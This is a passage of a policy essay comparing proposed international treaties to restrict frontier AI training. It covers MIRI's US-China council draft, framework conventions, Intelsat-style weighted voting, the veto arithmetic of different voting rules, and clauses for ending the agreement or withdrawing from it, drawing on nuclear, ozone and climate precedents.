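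Procedure did make the talks worse, but in nearly the opposite way to the one Guerreschi has in mind. Baruch's attack on the veto was easy for the Soviet Union to oppose. *The Failure of the U.N. Atomic Energy Commission* points out that Gromyko could answer it within days, before he was ready to discuss the plan's substance. The veto also reassured the Soviet government, which was usually outnumbered in the Council. Time's *Atomic Age* reported that when Baruch pressed for an immediate vote, most of the Commission opposed him. In November Stalin had approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, which a more patient negotiator might have explored. Given the Soviet bomb programme, doing so probably would not have led to a deal.

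### Two states in charge

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a limit that some existing models exceed, and would require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

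Any country could join the treaty, but an executive council would govern it, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The council would decide by consensus and could add members, although MIRI's 2026 *Summary* describes it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of those two. A technical body would propose changes to limits and definitions, and either country could veto them. In an emergency the head of that body could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

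Amendments would take effect as soon as the council agreed on them. Other parties could suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years, but could not vote. A country that disliked an amendment could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to remove or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. After leaving, it could still face sanctions, and in the last resort military action, if it worked towards superintelligence. The right to leave would therefore protect a weak state much less than it does in other organisations.

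A second draft associated with MIRI, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has very different rules. A majority of the executive council can approve changes to technical definitions, but every party must accept an amendment to the main text. If the council recommends an amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Letting any party block an amendment gives small states more protection, but it would make the main text very hard to change.

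The two-state version suits the distribution of power better, and only two governments can block a decision. But either could use its veto where action is most needed. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site requires the council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues borrow the idea, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it, although no party requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Scher and colleagues rely partly on each country's own intelligence agencies to compensate for this weakness in their proposal.

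Deadlock over the training limit would also benefit a state that wanted looser limits, which could cause it simply by withholding consent. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, if the council failed to agree on a lower limit for two years, developers could do with the same number of operations what had previously taken nine times as many. The draft restricts research to slow this trend, but if the restrictions were only partly effective, the treaty would constrain AI development less over time, even though its text stayed the same.

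### A framework first

Other proposals begin with a framework convention. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas discussed one in a 2024 book chapter as an alternative to piecemeal rules. The same year, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published its own plan. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) summarises the plan's two restrictions. Only a joint international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed. The plan describes these levels in words, so governments would still have to define them in terms inspectors could measure.

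The record of framework conventions is mixed.

| Subject | Framework adopted | First protocol adopted | Protocol in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 1985 | 1987 | 1989 |
| Climate | 1992 | 1997 | 2005 |
| Tobacco | 2003 | 2012 | 2018 |

The ozone talks moved quickly because few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were on the way, and alarming measurements over Antarctica appeared two months after the framework was adopted. A framework can keep governments meeting and sharing evidence until similar conditions arise, but it can't create those conditions. Fearon also expects states to settle for vague agreements of this kind when they doubt they could enforce a substantive one.

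A framework treaty for AI would at least have to include a voting rule for adopting protocols. The climate convention left that rule to its first conference, where a few oil exporters could block it. Even the four years the ozone treaties took to get from framework to binding law would be slow for frontier AI.

The ozone framework imposed no limits while governments studied the problem. Finke suggests that an AI agreement could instead impose limits immediately and decide later when to relax them. This would remove the delay, but it would also remove the main attraction of a framework, which is that reluctant states can join without giving anything up.

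### Votes in proportion to a stake

Some proposals for a joint AI project take Intelsat as their model. Eleven countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites, and its members voted according to their investment. The American member began with 61 percent of the vote. Important decisions needed a vote at least 12.5 percentage points larger than the largest member's share, so the United States could block anything but needed some allies to act. A permanent agreement in 1973 based shares on use of the satellites and capped any member's vote at 40 percent.

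One plan for an AI version would likewise tie votes to equity and reserve seats on the governing board for countries with more than 1 percent of the investment. This could appeal to the United States, which would keep the most votes, and to its allies, which would get a share of a technology they could not easily build alone.

Intelsat organised partners well but did much less to win over a rival. It eventually had more than 140 members, including most developing countries, because they wanted the service. The Soviet Union stayed out, helped set up a competing system, Intersputnik, in 1971, and joined Intelsat only two decades later. China's position today is much closer to the Soviet Union's than to that of the Western European countries that bought shares in 1964. A treaty that limits AI also has fewer benefits to distribute than a satellite network does.

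The longer history of weighted voting is somewhat more encouraging for technical decisions. Forethought traces majority voting to the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Unanimity was impractical in these unions, their powers were narrow, and the experts who sat on them minded being outvoted less than diplomats did. Weighted votes came into use after the First World War in organisations that managed commodity trade.

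### Who could block what

Votes could also be weighted by each country's computing power. In *Trends in AI supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the AI supercomputer capacity in their data and China had 15 percent. These shares are rough because the data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. Suppose all 193 UN members take part and vote, and the other 191 have the remaining 10 percent between them.

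| Rule | Who can block adoption | Who can block entry into force | Who can block a new training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, with ratification by all | Any state | Any state | Any party |
| Two thirds of states | Any 65 states | Any 65 states | Just over a third of the parties |
| Majority of states and of computing power | The US, or any 97 states | The US, or any 97 states | The US, or half the parties |

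Consensus gives a state with no data centres the same veto as the United States. Under the two-thirds rule, the United States and China could not block a text even together, so the treaty could enter into force without either of them and limit almost nothing. Under the double majority, the United States could block a text but China could not, because its 15 percent share is far too small. China could vote no and stay outside the treaty once it entered into force.

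China would have its own veto only if the required share of computing power were above 85 percent. At 86 percent, the United States and China could each block a decision, but all the other states together could not do so on computing power alone. If China's share then fell from 15 to 13 percent, it would lose its veto. If the other states' share grew from 10 to 15 percent, they would gain a collective veto.

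A cap like Intelsat's could produce a similar result. If no state could cast more than 40 percent of the computing votes, and the surplus went to the others in proportion to their own shares, China would have 36 percent. With a two-thirds threshold, China and the capped state could each block a decision, but the rest could not. Intelsat, however, divided the surplus equally among the other members, which here would leave China with about 15 percent.

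Kyoto's entry-into-force clause shows how requiring such shares can make a treaty depend on one country. The United States accounted for about 36 percent of the industrialised countries' 1990 emissions and Russia for 17 percent. Once the United States had refused to ratify, the protocol could not reach its required 55 percent without Russia. Russia did not ratify until late 2004, after the EU had agreed to support its bid to join the WTO.

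Computing power has drawbacks as a measure that emissions in a past year did not have. A government could gain votes by building more data centres, even though the treaty is meant to restrain AI. American companies also own data centres abroad, so the result depends on whether data centres are counted by owner or by location. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan would have few votes despite their importance in chip production. Naming the critical states, as the test ban treaty does, would avoid these problems but give each of those states a veto.

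The last column matters more for AI than for most subjects because the limit on computing power may need to change often. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review has the parties meet at least once a year to revise the limit, and other researchers suggest revising such limits every couple of months. States could not ratify amendments at that pace. They would have to agree in advance to be bound by votes, as the ozone treaty's parties did, or delegate the decision to a technical body.

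A state can also lose most by being outvoted at this stage, because the result binds it. The United States and China would probably refuse to join if two thirds of the other parties could tighten the limits on their developers, just as the United States rejected the seabed rules that three quarters of the parties could have changed.

### How the agreement ends

Most of these proposals give more detail on how to impose limits than on how to lift them. Finke looked at eight earlier sets of agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. The agreements mostly regulated how an unhappy member could leave.

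Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Scher and colleagues' draft has no end date, and only the council can lift the limits.

A treaty with no end date lets a cautious government keep the limits in place by refusing to lift them, while a fixed term lets a government that wants to resume development wait for the limits to expire. A fixed term might make the first agreement easier to reach, as in Fearon's model, but developers could also spend the final year preparing to race, as Finke acknowledges.

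Finke assumes that the parties are the NATO members and China, 33 states in all, and requires all of them to agree on the conditions. Any one state could therefore prevent the planned transition, although Finke mentions that a smaller group could decide instead. A party could withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so a party could leave in time to respond to an outsider that was catching up. Scher and colleagues want twelve months' notice so that the other parties can make sure the departing state no longer has the means to build dangerous AI.

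### Starting with a few states or with all of them

A negotiation that starts with the critical states has the fewest vetoes to overcome. Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty is most responsive when few parties have to agree to change it. They think a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly everyone else through its influence, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions. The best argument for this approach's legitimacy is that the states whose leading developers would have to stop are the ones consenting. The rest of the world would get protection it could not provide for itself.

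But other countries would share the burden with those two. The draft bans unmonitored clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares that to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, and many countries have several. Guerreschi argued in 2025 that other states would refuse to comply with strict bans and inspections if they had no part in writing them. This is the best reason to include all states from the start, and it is plausible because compliance with many treaties is uneven.

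Starting with talks open to all states can also be faster if the critical states are unwilling to negotiate. The General Assembly can open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear weapons ban, which states finished negotiating within months. Such talks could prepare definitions and inspection methods for the two leading powers to use later. But if the aim is to limit frontier AI as soon as possible, agreeing on a text without those powers saves no time, and it may make them less willing to accept terms that others wrote.

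The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty combined the two approaches. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated its core between themselves and presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1967. States without nuclear weapons then won changes, including a promise of disarmament talks and a conference after 25 years at which a majority would decide how long to extend the treaty. The General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The treaty entered into force in 1970, once Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and 40 other states had ratified it.

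About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many experts feared in the 1960s. But France and China stayed out until 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Scher and colleagues think even one such exception would be too many for superintelligence. The wider consultation on the treaty took about ten months, which is longer than the lead Finke assumes the United States has over China in AI.
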